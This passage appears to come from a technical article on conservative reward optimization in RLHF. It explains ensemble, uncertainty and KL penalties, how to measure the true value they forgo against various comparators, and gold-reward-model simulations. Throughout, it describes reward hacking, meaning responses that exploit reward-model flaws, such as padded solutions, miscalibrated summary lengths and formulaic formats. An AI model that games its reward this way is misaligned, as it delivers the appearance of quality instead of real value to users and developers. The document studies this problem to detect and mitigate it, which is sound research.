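# Measuring the true value that conservative reward optimization gives up

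## Why optimizing a learned reward cautiously can lose value

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to another model's output, most often a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, or they sample many responses and keep the one with the highest score. In both cases, the score is only a proxy for true value, which is how well a response meets the intended goal. The proxy is least reliable for responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

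Conservative optimization, also called pessimism, is a family of methods that allow for errors in the learned reward. They optimize a deliberately lowered estimate of that reward, or they keep the language model close to its earlier behaviour. This prevents real failures, but it also rules out some responses that are better than any it allows. A developer who counts only the failures prevented will miss that loss.

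### From preferences to an optimized policy

The training data for a reward model usually come from comparisons: a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard statistical model for such data, named after Bradley and Terry, makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

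Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of zero into one half and a large negative or positive difference into nearly 0 or 1. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Those choices are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual agreement rate between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent. Comparisons also determine only the differences between scores, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out, so adding ten to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference.

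With a reward model in hand, the simplest way to optimize is best-of-N. The developer draws N responses from the reference policy (the language model as it stood before optimization, viewed as a probability distribution over responses) and returns the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how far this moves the outputs is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new policy π, of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies are identical. For best-of-N the standard formula is

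KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived by giving every possible response a rank u under the score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A draw from the reference policy has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of N draws falls below u with probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws gives log N − (N − 1)/N, where the first term comes from the factor N and the second from u^(N−1). The result is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 draws and about 5.9 for 1,000.

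The formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this and gave a counterexample to the equality that earlier papers had assumed. If the reference policy produces one of two outputs with equal probability, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the N draws contain no duplicates, as is normal for long free-form text.

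The other common method is reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. This can move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimization, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

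Both methods search for high scores, and a high score can come from high true value or from an error in the reward model. Gao and colleagues call it overoptimization when the search goes on so long that true value, after an initial gain, begins to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Four ways to lower the score

Two of the usual remedies need an ensemble, that is, several reward models R₁ to R_k that differ in their random seeds or training data. The bluntest rule takes the lowest score in the ensemble:

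R_min(x, y) = minᵢ Rᵢ(x, y)

Taking the minimum score across an ensemble of reward models penalizes any response that even one member scores low. As long as one member does not overestimate a bad response, the inflated scores from the others have no effect. But one mistakenly low score also penalizes a good response, and adding members can never raise the minimum. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can reduce performance for this reason. The rule also depends on the members sharing a common zero. If one model scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that model's score, so Eisenstein and colleagues add a training term that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards a sum of zero.

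A milder rule subtracts a multiple λ of the ensemble's variance from its mean:

R(x, y) = mean(Rᵢ) − λ · variance(Rᵢ)

Subtracting λ times the variance of an ensemble's scores from their mean penalizes disagreement, whether the outlying scores are high or low. Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 2, while four of them give response B 2.5 and the fifth gives it 7.5. B's mean is 3.5 and its variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N, B's penalized score is 1.5. A has no variance and stays at 2, so the rule picks A even though every model scores B higher.

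Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) explain where such results come from in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They derive a single pessimistic score, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], averaged over the plausible values of the reward, with a smaller β giving more weight to the low ones. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. The variance penalty matches it exactly only if the plausible rewards follow a normal distribution. When the ensemble's scores are skewed, the penalty can push a response below the lowest score any member gave it, which, they note, no distribution over those scores can justify. The exact expression never goes below that minimum, and it would have kept B.

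The third rule is a lower confidence bound, the reward model's score minus a multiple of its estimated uncertainty α:

r_LCB(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · α(x, y)

The responses this penalizes depend on how α is built. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses and use its prediction error as α, so the penalty falls on responses that look atypical. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has the reward model output a distribution instead of a single number and subtracts an uncertainty computed from such distributions. Its stated aim is to keep the policy out of regions where the reward model lacks confidence.

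Last comes the KL penalty, the usual companion of reinforcement learning. The training reward becomes

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and the policy that maximizes it on average is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). In other words, every β points of extra score multiply a response's odds by about 2.7. The penalty applies to any response that has become more probable than it was under the reference policy, and the reason for the change makes no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues object that it does not address reward-model errors directly, and that a developer wants the policy to leave the reference wherever improvement is assured. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues the penalty had about the same effect on their stand-in for true value as stopping the training early, although they suspected that this result was sensitive to the training settings.

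### Why good responses draw the same penalty

These quantities measure a low outlying score, disagreement, unfamiliarity or distance, not error. They tend to be high both for responses that exploit a flaw in the score and for responses that are good in a way the training data did not contain. Suppose a reward model is trained on ordinary worked solutions to mathematics problems. A padded solution that imitates rigour and a correct three-line argument by an unusual route may both lie far from that data, and a penalty on distance from the data cannot distinguish between them.

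Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a version of best-of-N that keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the reference policy. Yu and colleagues call it overly conservative because it blocks genuinely better responses that lie slightly outside the familiar range and treats all unfamiliar responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own method is more selective because it calculates a separate penalty for each response, but it still assumes that good responses are typical. They write that α must be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, so that the lowered score stays below the true reward and comes close to it for good responses. If a good response is atypical, it gets a large α, its lowered score falls far below its true value, and a familiar mediocre response can beat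 it.

In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a school mathematics problem, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 gave a wrong answer, and the uncertainty penalty moved it down to 996th place. They think the penalty was probably large because the response did not follow the required answer format. Lowering its rank was right, but the formatting seems to have been the reason, so a correct solution with the same formatting would presumably have been ranked low too.

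For ensembles the mismatch has an exact form, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out. Split each model's error into a part c that all J models share and an independent part u that is peculiar to each. Then

variance of the averaged score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

The second line does not include the shared part. Suppose five models have no shared error and individual errors of variance 1. Their disagreement is 0.8, but the error of their average has a variance of only 0.2, so a disagreement penalty lowers the scores of responses whose average score was fairly accurate. If the five instead share one error of variance 1 and have no individual errors, disagreement is zero, the penalty vanishes, and the average is as wrong as any single model. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared part can never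 be determined from the scores alone, because an ensemble whose models are all right about a response can produce the same scores as one whose models are all wrong about it. Telling the two apart requires some outside evidence of quality.

Reward models disagree often enough for this to matter. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of their tasks, all with nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, in both summarization and dialogue. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning. A penalty on disagreement therefore tends to grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, even when the policy is improving.

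Some of the shortfall occurs whatever penalty the developer chooses. Huang and colleagues prove a lower limit on it that depends on a coverage coefficient C. To compute C, divide the probability a better policy gives a response by the probability the reference policy gives it, then average this ratio over the better policy's responses. If the better policy always gives one particular response, C is one over that response's probability under the reference policy, so C is large when the reference policy rarely gives that response. For any algorithm, there is a case in which its true value falls short of a better policy's by at least ¼·√(C·ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses. With ε at 0.01, the limit is 0.025 for C = 100 and 0.25 for C = 10,000. These are worst cases, and a real reward model may do better. *Uncertainty Quantification for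 Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies a statistical lower confidence bound to best-of-N, and its performance guarantee similarly weakens as the preference data cover the best responses less well. A penalty on unfamiliar responses adds a further loss.

### When caution returns the reference policy

Pushed far enough, caution gives up the whole benefit of optimization. The clearest case is in Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They consider a set S of candidate reward models, all reasonably consistent with the preference data, and look for the policy π that does best under the least favourable member:

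maximize over π the minimum over r in S of: E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first two terms give the policy's average advantage over the reference policy according to candidate r. The reference policy scores zero under every candidate because it has no advantage over, or divergence from, itself. Any other policy must score above zero under all of them to be chosen over it. Fisch and colleagues remark that if S is too rich, the resulting policy must be nearly identical to the reference policy, because some member of S may penalize any given departure from it.

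If even one reward model in S gives every response the same score, the reference policy is the only optimum, however strongly the other candidates favour a change. Under that model every policy earns the same reward, so the KL term gives any departure from the reference policy a negative value. But a set that is too small may contain no good approximation to the true reward. Fisch and colleagues therefore want the smallest set that still contains a reasonable one, though nobody can check directly whether a set meets this condition without knowing the true reward.

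The other rules have similar limits. As β in the KL penalty grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and the policy approaches π_ref. As λ in a lower confidence bound grows, the score stops affecting the choice and best-of-N returns the candidate with the lowest estimated uncertainty. Under Yu and colleagues' construction of α, that candidate is the most ordinary response in the batch.

### Why the loss is hard to see

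Reading an optimized policy's output can reveal reward hacks. Eisenstein and colleagues found several this way that persisted even with an ensemble: summaries that were too short after tuning for factual accuracy, summaries that were too wordy after tuning for quality, and an assistant that relied on formulaic answer formats. Reading the output can't reveal the good responses that a penalty suppressed, because the policy doesn't produce them.

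Best-of-N sampling generates the N − 1 losing candidates, so a researcher who stores them can score them afterwards. Reinforcement learning leaves fewer rejected responses to score, because the penalty makes some responses so improbable during training that the finished policy never generates them and no log contains them.

Ordinary feedback also misses good responses that the reward model underrates, because they never reach a reader. They get no label and may well keep their low scores in the next round of training. When the model overrates a response, by contrast, someone reads it and objects, and the objection can go into the next round's training data. The charts that developers watch during training don't reveal the loss either, since a cautious run should show a lower proxy reward than an incautious one whether the penalty removed exploits or good work. To tell the two apart, someone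 has to review the rejected responses, or train a less cautious policy for comparison, and judge the results by a standard other than the score that the penalty lowered.

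## Choosing the baseline and defining the loss

What caution costs depends on what the developer would have done instead. Write J(π) for the average true value of the responses that a policy π produces. Then

value forgone = J(comparator) − J(conservative policy)

where the comparator is the policy or selection rule that would have taken the conservative one's place. A positive number means that caution lost value, and a negative number means that it helped. Huang and colleagues work with the same difference under the name of regret, and their definition also leaves the choice of comparator open.

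That choice can reverse the result. Yu and colleagues had a small language model answer three sets of questions with known answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning problems (BBH-Hard). They drew up to 512 responses per question and selected one, either by the reward model's score or by that score minus their uncertainty penalty. The percentages of correct answers were:

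| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious rule, N = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Unpenalized score, N = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Unpenalized score, best N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Value forgone at the same N | −9.6 | −1.6 | −9.3 |
| Value forgone against the best N | −1.8 | 1.4 | 6.3 |

On BBH-Hard, conservative optimization scored 9.3 points higher than an unpenalized search run to the end, but 6.3 points lower than an unpenalized search stopped at the right moment.

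### Five comparators

Comparison with the reference policy shows whether cautious optimization improved anything at all. Value forgone is normally negative here, and its size is the gain that remains after the penalty. This comparison also catches a case that a same-budget comparison misses. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using 32 stored responses per prompt. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests, three of the reward models did harm from the first extra candidate onwards. Taking the best of 32 by Nemotron-340B's score lowered the share of correct programs by 0.076 compared with taking one response at random, and using InternLM2-7B's score lowered it by 0.171. A cautious rule that only undid this damage would look successful compared with best-of-32, even though it was no better than the reference policy.

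Comparing the penalized optimizer with an unpenalized one isolates the effect of the penalty, provided that the candidates, the reward models, and the number of draws or training steps stay the same. Published comparisons often change more than the penalty. Coste and colleagues report that their ensemble rules improved best-of-N by up to about 30 per cent with clean training labels and up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong, but their baseline is a single reward model. With clean labels, the plain average of the five models, which involves no caution, shared in the 30 per cent gain, so the gain can't be attributed to caution. With noisy labels, the average overoptimized and the cautious rules did not. Measuring how much caution contributed there requires comparing the cautious rules with the average of the same five models.

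The developer might have needed no penalty, only less optimization. Comparing the penalized optimizer with an unpenalized one stopped at its best point tests this. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call that point the hacking threshold, which is the setting, such as the number of candidates N, at which overoptimization begins. This baseline is hard to beat. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N with an ideally chosen N can do as well as any method when no good response is too improbable under the reference policy. Yu and colleagues remark that Huang's cautious method struggles to outperform best-of-N at its best N.

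The best rule using the same information as the conservative policy can draw only on the candidates, their scores and the existing preference data. The avoidable loss is how much better this rule performs than the conservative policy. Nobody can search every possible rule, but any rule that beats the policy with the same inputs sets a lower limit on that loss. Yu and colleagues tried one such rule, which ignored the reward model's score and picked the most familiar-looking response. At N = 512 it scored 11.9 per cent on MATH-500 and 22.1 per cent on BBH-Hard, so their combined rule had an avoidable loss of at least 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 11.1 on BBH-Hard. However, they could tell only from the test answers that it was better to ignore the reward model.

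The last baseline is the oracle, which picks the best candidate according to whatever the study treats as true value, such as a large reward model, a correct answer, a human judgement or a simulator's reward. It measures the most true value that selection could have obtained from the candidates. When answers are either right or wrong, the oracle succeeds whenever at least one candidate is right. If each of 64 independent draws has a 0.05 probability of being right, the oracle succeeds on 96 per cent of prompts. Reward models generally fall well short of this. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The oracle's accuracy rose quickly with the number of candidates, N, while selection by a reward model often improved more slowly,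 levelled off or declined.

The whole shortfall from the oracle splits into two parts:

J(oracle) − J(conservative) = [J(best rule) − J(conservative)] + [J(oracle) − J(best rule)]

The first bracket is the avoidable loss, and the second is the information gap, which no rule with the same inputs could close. Theoretical results limit what those inputs can support. Huang and colleagues derive a worst-case shortfall from the reward model's error, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) bounds the gain that any policy can get from a limited number of preference comparisons.

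The oracle alone is a poor guide to what a developer could have kept, as research on a related problem shows. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) studies when to cut short a language model's chain of reasoning. An oracle that knew the correct answer and stopped each chain at its best point gained 1.8 percentage points of accuracy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None of 44 practical stopping configurations improved accuracy while generating less text, and those that generated less text lost between 0.9 and 45.5 points.

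### The best stopping point depends on the answers

A researcher needs true values to find where an unpenalized optimizer should have stopped. For best-of-N, one stored pool of candidates is enough. Suppose a prompt has four candidates with true values 0, 0, 1 and 0, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score. Best-of-1 is a random draw, so it is right a quarter of the time. The correct answer is the higher scorer in two of the six pairs, so best-of-2 is right a third of the time. It is the top scorer in one of the four triples, so best-of-3 is right a quarter of the time, and best-of-4 is always wrong. With four draws, the reference policy therefore scores 0.25 in true value, the unpenalized optimizer scores 0, the same optimizer stopped at its best point scores 0.33, and the oracle scores 1.

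Gui and colleagues give the general formula for a pool of K candidates:

V(N) = Σⱼ rⱼ · (j − 1 choose N − 1) / (K choose N)

Here rⱼ is the true value of the candidate with the jth-lowest score, and the fraction is the probability that this candidate is the highest scorer among N random picks. One pool gives the comparator's value at every N up to K, but only if the true values are known. HedgeTune, the algorithm Khalaf and colleagues use to locate the hacking threshold, also requires true rewards as well as proxy scores. A developer choosing N for new prompts has no true rewards for them, so must reuse a setting from older, labelled prompts.

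The comparator's advantage grows when the researcher picks N on the same prompts that supply the reported score. Suppose true accuracy is 10 per cent at each of ten values of N, and each is measured on a separate set of 500 prompts. Each measurement then has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the highest of the ten averages about 12 per cent. Luck therefore adds about two points to both the comparator's score and the measured value forgone. Researchers usually test every N on the same prompts, which correlates the errors and reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Yu and colleagues take their best-N figures from the test questions themselves, so luck could account for some of the 1.4 points that caution appears to lose on MATH-500. It is a less likely explanation for the 6.3 points on BBH-Hard.

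Gui and colleagues found that false peaks arise easily. In some of their simulations, true value provably cannot decline, yet curves still peaked at an intermediate N by chance. They also scored 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems with two reward models, giving each model four versions of the input. Accuracy was highest at some N below 256 in five of the eight combinations, but the later fall was too large to be explained by chance in only one of them, where accuracy fell by 0.060 from a peak at N = 4. A researcher who treated all five peaks as real would have credited the comparator with four stopping points that the data do not support.

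Their remedy is to choose N on half of the prompts and measure the result on the other half. They capped N only where the top-scoring eighth of the responses was, on average, correct less often than the responses as a whole. In nine of 130 such tests, the cap produced a gain clearly above zero on the other half, and eight of those nine were in programming. Splitting the data keeps a lucky choice of N from inflating the measured gain. The method still requires correct answers for the half that sets the cap, and it finds the best N only within the range searched. In one simulation, true value was still rising at N = 512, even though theory guarantees that it eventually declines.

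A stopping rule that needed no labels would be a fairer comparator. Yano and colleagues propose one. It fits two bell curves to the scores drawn so far, treats the higher curve as the correct answers and the lower one as the wrong answers, and estimates the N at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

n* = exp[(μ_high − μ_low)² / (2(σ_low − σ_high)²)]

μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of each curve. The rule considers stopping only if the lower curve is the wider one, because only then do wrong answers eventually produce the highest scores. The estimate is delicate. With means one point apart, a difference of 0.4 between the standard deviations puts n* at 23, and a difference of 0.3 puts it at 259. If wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones, the rule gets the two groups the wrong way round. In tests with a reward model especially prone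 to overoptimization, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the problem sets where accuracy eventually fell. Where accuracy kept rising, stopping early could not improve it.

The conservative policy can benefit from hindsight too. Coste and colleagues show their variance penalty at the strength that performed best and, in their main reinforcement-learning comparison, give each method the KL penalty with the best final result, with the gold standard as judge in both cases. Such tuning can understate the value that caution gives up. In the table from Yu and colleagues, the loss is overstated if the unpenalized rule gets its best N while the cautious rule must use N = 512. When both get their best N, the cautious rule scores 82.6, 12.3 and 18.5 per cent on the three sets, and value forgone is −3.3, −0.8 and −1.2, so the loss on MATH-500 and BBH-Hard disappears. A fair test tunes both rules by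 the same procedure on one set of prompts and compares them on another.

### A worked example with three answers

Suppose that three reward models score the candidate answers to each prompt as follows:

| Answer | Scores | Minimum | Mean | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar and sound | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: unfamiliar and excellent | 9, 8, 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| C: an exploit | 10, 9, 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

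A and B are always available, and C appears in a share q of prompts. The minimum rule always picks A and earns a true value of 6. The mean rule picks C where it is present and B otherwise, so on average it earns

9(1 − q) + 2q = 9 − 7q

Compared with the mean rule, the minimum rule gives up 3 − 7q in value, where q is the frequency of exploits. This loss is 1.6 at q = 0.2, zero at q = 3/7 (about 0.43) and −1.2 at q = 0.6, with the same reward models and rules in each case.

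Whether a cleverer rule could have done better with the same scores is a separate matter. C beats B on all three models, so any fixed scoring rule that rises with the models' scores ranks C above B. That leaves three possible orders:

- A comes first. The rule always picks A and earns 6.
- A comes last. The rule picks what the mean rule picks and earns 9 − 7q.
- A falls between C and B. The rule picks C where it is present and A otherwise, which earns 6 − 4q and never beats 6.

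The best such rule earns max(6, 9 − 7q).

A developer can end up with the worst of these orders by accident, because a moderate variance penalty can do worse than either a strong one or none. B and C have the same variance, about 4.7, so a penalty with λ = 0.3 takes 1.4 points from each. The penalized scores are 6 for A, 5.6 for B and 6.6 for C. This rule therefore rejects the excellent answer and accepts the exploit, and at q = 0.2 it earns 5.2, less than the minimum rule or the mean rule. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is large enough that A is always chosen, and at λ = 0.1 it is too small to change the mean rule's choices.

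The oracle always picks B and earns 9, so the minimum rule falls 3 points short of it whatever q is. The make-up of those 3 points does depend on q:

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean rule | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Best fixed rule that rises with the scores | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Oracle | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Value forgone against the mean rule | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Avoidable loss | 1.6 | 0 |
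| Information gap | 1.4 | 3.0 |

At q = 0.2 the developer has been too cautious and could recover 1.6 points by switching to the mean. The other 1.4 points are lost because C displaces B on 20% of prompts, which loses 7 points each time. Recovering them would require a way to tell B from C, such as a human check. At q = 0.6 the minimum rule is already the best available, and the entire shortfall comes from missing information.

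The other two comparators are the reference policy and the unpenalized optimizer stopped at its best point. If a single draw from the reference policy nearly always gives A, that policy is worth about 6, and the minimum rule neither gains nor loses against it. If the only choices are a single draw and a full search by the mean score, the optimizer earns the larger of 6 and 9 − 7q, the same as the best fixed rule.

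The split assumes that the developer knows whether the share q is above or below 3/7, and that only rules that rise with the scores are allowed. The scores don't reveal q, because the reward models score C like a slightly better B, but a small hand-checked sample would give an estimate. Because the value of the mean rule is linear in q, an average estimate of q is enough to make the choice. The mean rule is the better bet if that estimate is below 3/7. Without the restriction on rules, a rule written to pick out the exact pattern 9, 8, 4 would earn 9 every time, but only someone who already knew the true values would think to write it. The figures also depend on the true values being right, and most of them would change if the judge undervalued B.

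Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive a related split for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Their comparator is the optimal policy. Suppose that the log contains many trials of one action, worth 1, and a single trial of each of 100 others, all worth 0. If each trial carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 100 single-trial estimates averages about 2.5, so a policy that trusts the estimates will almost always choose a worthless action. Jin and colleagues call this part of the loss spurious correlation. A penalty Γ removes it if Γ is, with high probability, at least as large as the error of every estimate. What remains is at most

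2 · (the sum of Γ over the steps that the optimal policy takes, on average)

The remainder, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, is small if the log covers the optimal policy's actions well, even if it covers everything else poorly. For a class of problems with linear structure, they prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the problem's size. Intrinsic uncertainty corresponds to the information gap. Spurious correlation is an avoidable loss that the incautious policy suffers, whereas in the three-answer example at q = 0.2, the cautious rule suffers the avoidable loss.

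### Units and averages

Value forgone is a difference, so it needs a unit that makes differences meaningful. A reward model's raw score is a poor unit because its zero point is arbitrary. If a cautious policy raises the gold score from 0.4 to 0.7, the improvement is 75 per cent, but adding one point to every score makes the same improvement 21 per cent. The gains of 30 and 75 per cent that Coste and colleagues report are percentages of a gold reward model's score, so they have no fixed meaning across studies. One remedy is to standardize the reward by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the gold scores among the reference policy's responses. Another is to set the zero at the reference policy's average score, so that a percentage becomes a share of the gain from optimization.

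Scales can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) makes them comparable by using a high percentile κ of each prompt's reward distribution as a benchmark. It converts a reward v into e^v/(e^v + e^κ), the probability under the Bradley–Terry model that the response is preferred to the benchmark. This works for deciding when to stop sampling, but it gives every response above the benchmark the same utility. Measuring forgone value this way would hide the loss that matters most here, because a rule that replaced an outstanding response with one just above the benchmark would appear to lose nothing.

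Accuracy has a fixed meaning and needs no rescaling, but it scores a clumsy correct solution the same as a brilliant one. Win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one policy's response to the other's, measures how often a policy is better but not by how much. In the example with three answers, if q = 0.45, the mean rule beats the minimum rule on 55 per cent of prompts. Yet its average true value is 5.85, against 6 for the minimum rule, because it gains 3 points when it wins and loses 4 when it loses. The more cautious minimum rule is therefore worse by win rate but better by average true value. Offline reinforcement-learning benchmarks usually report a normalized return, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. This puts different tasks on one scale, but a ten-point difference may be trivial in one task and serious in another.

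Whatever the unit, an average over prompts or tasks can hide a large effect on a few of them. Gui and colleagues' cap on N raised the share of correct answers by 0.0085 over best-of-32, averaged across all 65 pairings of a task with a reward model. On the six pairings where high scores were a sign of wrong answers, it raised the share by 0.092. Those six account for nearly all of the effect, since 6 × 0.092 and 65 × 0.0085 are both about 0.55. The cap helped in this case, but averaging would also dilute a loss confined to a few kinds of prompt, and responses that are both excellent and unfamiliar are likely to be rare.

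Gains and losses can also cancel in the average. At q = 3/7, the minimum rule has the same average true value as the mean rule, but it loses 3 points on four prompts in seven and gains 4 points on the other three. A study can show both effects by comparing the rules on each prompt and totaling the losses and gains separately.

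## Measuring the loss with a stand-in gold reward model

Value forgone is a difference between true values, but nobody can observe the true value of a response to an open-ended request such as drafting a letter. Human ratings can stand in for true values, but comparing several policies at many levels of optimization takes a great many ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by replacing the human judges with a large reward model. Their simulation defines the large model's scores as the true values. The optimizer has access only to proxies trained on the large model's preference labels, just as a real reward model is a proxy trained on human preference labels.

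### Running the simulation

The researcher first fixes the large model, usually called the gold reward model. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT models. Coste and colleagues used one with 7 billion, and Aouad and colleagues one with 70 billion. The gold model is normally much larger than the proxies so that they cannot fully capture its preferences, just as a reward model cannot fully capture human preferences. The gold model itself only approximates human judgement. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), for example, agreed with held-out human preferences 75.2 per cent of the time.

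Next, the reference policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model's scores determine the winner of each pair. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 of these comparisons and set aside a tenth for testing. They always recorded the higher-scoring response as the winner, which makes the labels less noisy than human ones. Coste and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of the labels at random to imitate human disagreement. In their noisy experiments, Aouad and colleagues instead drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry probability, and the lower-scoring response won 33.6 per cent of the comparisons.

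Random flipping reverses a comparison between a superb response and a poor one as often as a comparison between two nearly equal ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 gets the wrong label 45 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a pair whose scores differ by 3. Random flipping therefore destroys more of the evidence that a response is outstanding than Bradley–Terry noise does, and probably makes the proxies worse at identifying one.

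The researcher then trains the proxies on these labels. Gao and colleagues used proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, excluding two smaller ones that did little better than chance. Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Testing an ensemble requires several proxies, so Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds.

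Once the proxies are ready, the researcher optimizes the reference policy with the conservative rule and again without it, keeping everything else the same. Each version needs to run over a range of optimization pressure, because at a single setting one rule could be near its peak and the other far past it. The range covers a few to thousands of draws in best-of-N, and many saved checkpoints in reinforcement learning. The gold model then scores the output of both versions, and the difference at each setting is the value given up.

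Gao and colleagues make those scores comparable by setting the reference policy's average score to zero and dividing the gold scores by their standard deviation.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also measured, every 50 training steps, how often the proxy and the gold model agreed on which of two current responses was better. If agreement falls to 50 per cent, the proxy's choices are no better than a coin toss, so stopping there gives up little.

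### One pool of responses, several comparators

For best-of-N, the formula in the previous section gives the whole curve from one stored pool of responses. Gao and colleagues took the formula from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser. The estimate is unbiased because any N responses chosen from the pool without regard to score are N independent draws from the reference policy. It is also much less noisy than an estimate from a single fresh draw of N responses, since each stored response appears in many subsets.

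The same pool supplies most of the comparators. Sorting it by the conservative score gives the conservative policy's true value, sorting it by the plain ensemble mean gives the unpenalized optimizer's, and sorting it by the gold score gives the oracle's. Suppose that a pool holds four responses with gold scores of −1, 0, 1 and 2. For best-of-2, the formula weights them 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, from the lowest-ranked to the highest. The ensembles' rankings below are invented for illustration:

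| Sorted by | Gold scores, from lowest-ranked to highest | True value of best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of the ensemble | −1, 2, 0, 1 | 0.83 |
| Mean of the ensemble | −1, 0, 2, 1 | 1.17 |
| Gold score (oracle) | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.33 |

The minimum rule's gold reward is 0.33 lower than the mean rule's and 0.50 lower than the oracle's. All three rewards come from the same four responses, so much of the sampling noise cancels in the differences between them.

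The estimate gets noisier as N approaches the size of the pool, because fewer distinct subsets remain. When N equals the pool size, the figure for each prompt depends on a single response. Large pools also take a lot of computing time. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning can't reuse one pool of responses across penalty strengths, because each strength needs its own training run.

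### What a mistimed stop costs

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-N follows a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The researchers fitted the constants α and β separately for each proxy. α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before the gold score fell. The researchers settled on this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it extrapolated well when they tested it on new runs with N up to 60,000.

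The curve gives the cost of stopping at the wrong distance. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at the best distance, d* = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). Stopping at a fraction x of the best distance gives

R(xd*) = (xα/2β) · (α − xα/2) = x(2 − x) · α²/(4β)

The policy therefore keeps a share x(2 − x) of the peak gain, where x is its distance divided by the best distance. It keeps 75 per cent at either half the best distance (0.5 × 1.5) or one and a half times the best distance (1.5 × 0.5).

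For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different curve, R = d(α − β log d). The same steps put the peak where log d = α/β − 1, and the share kept is x(1 − log x). The two curves compare as follows:

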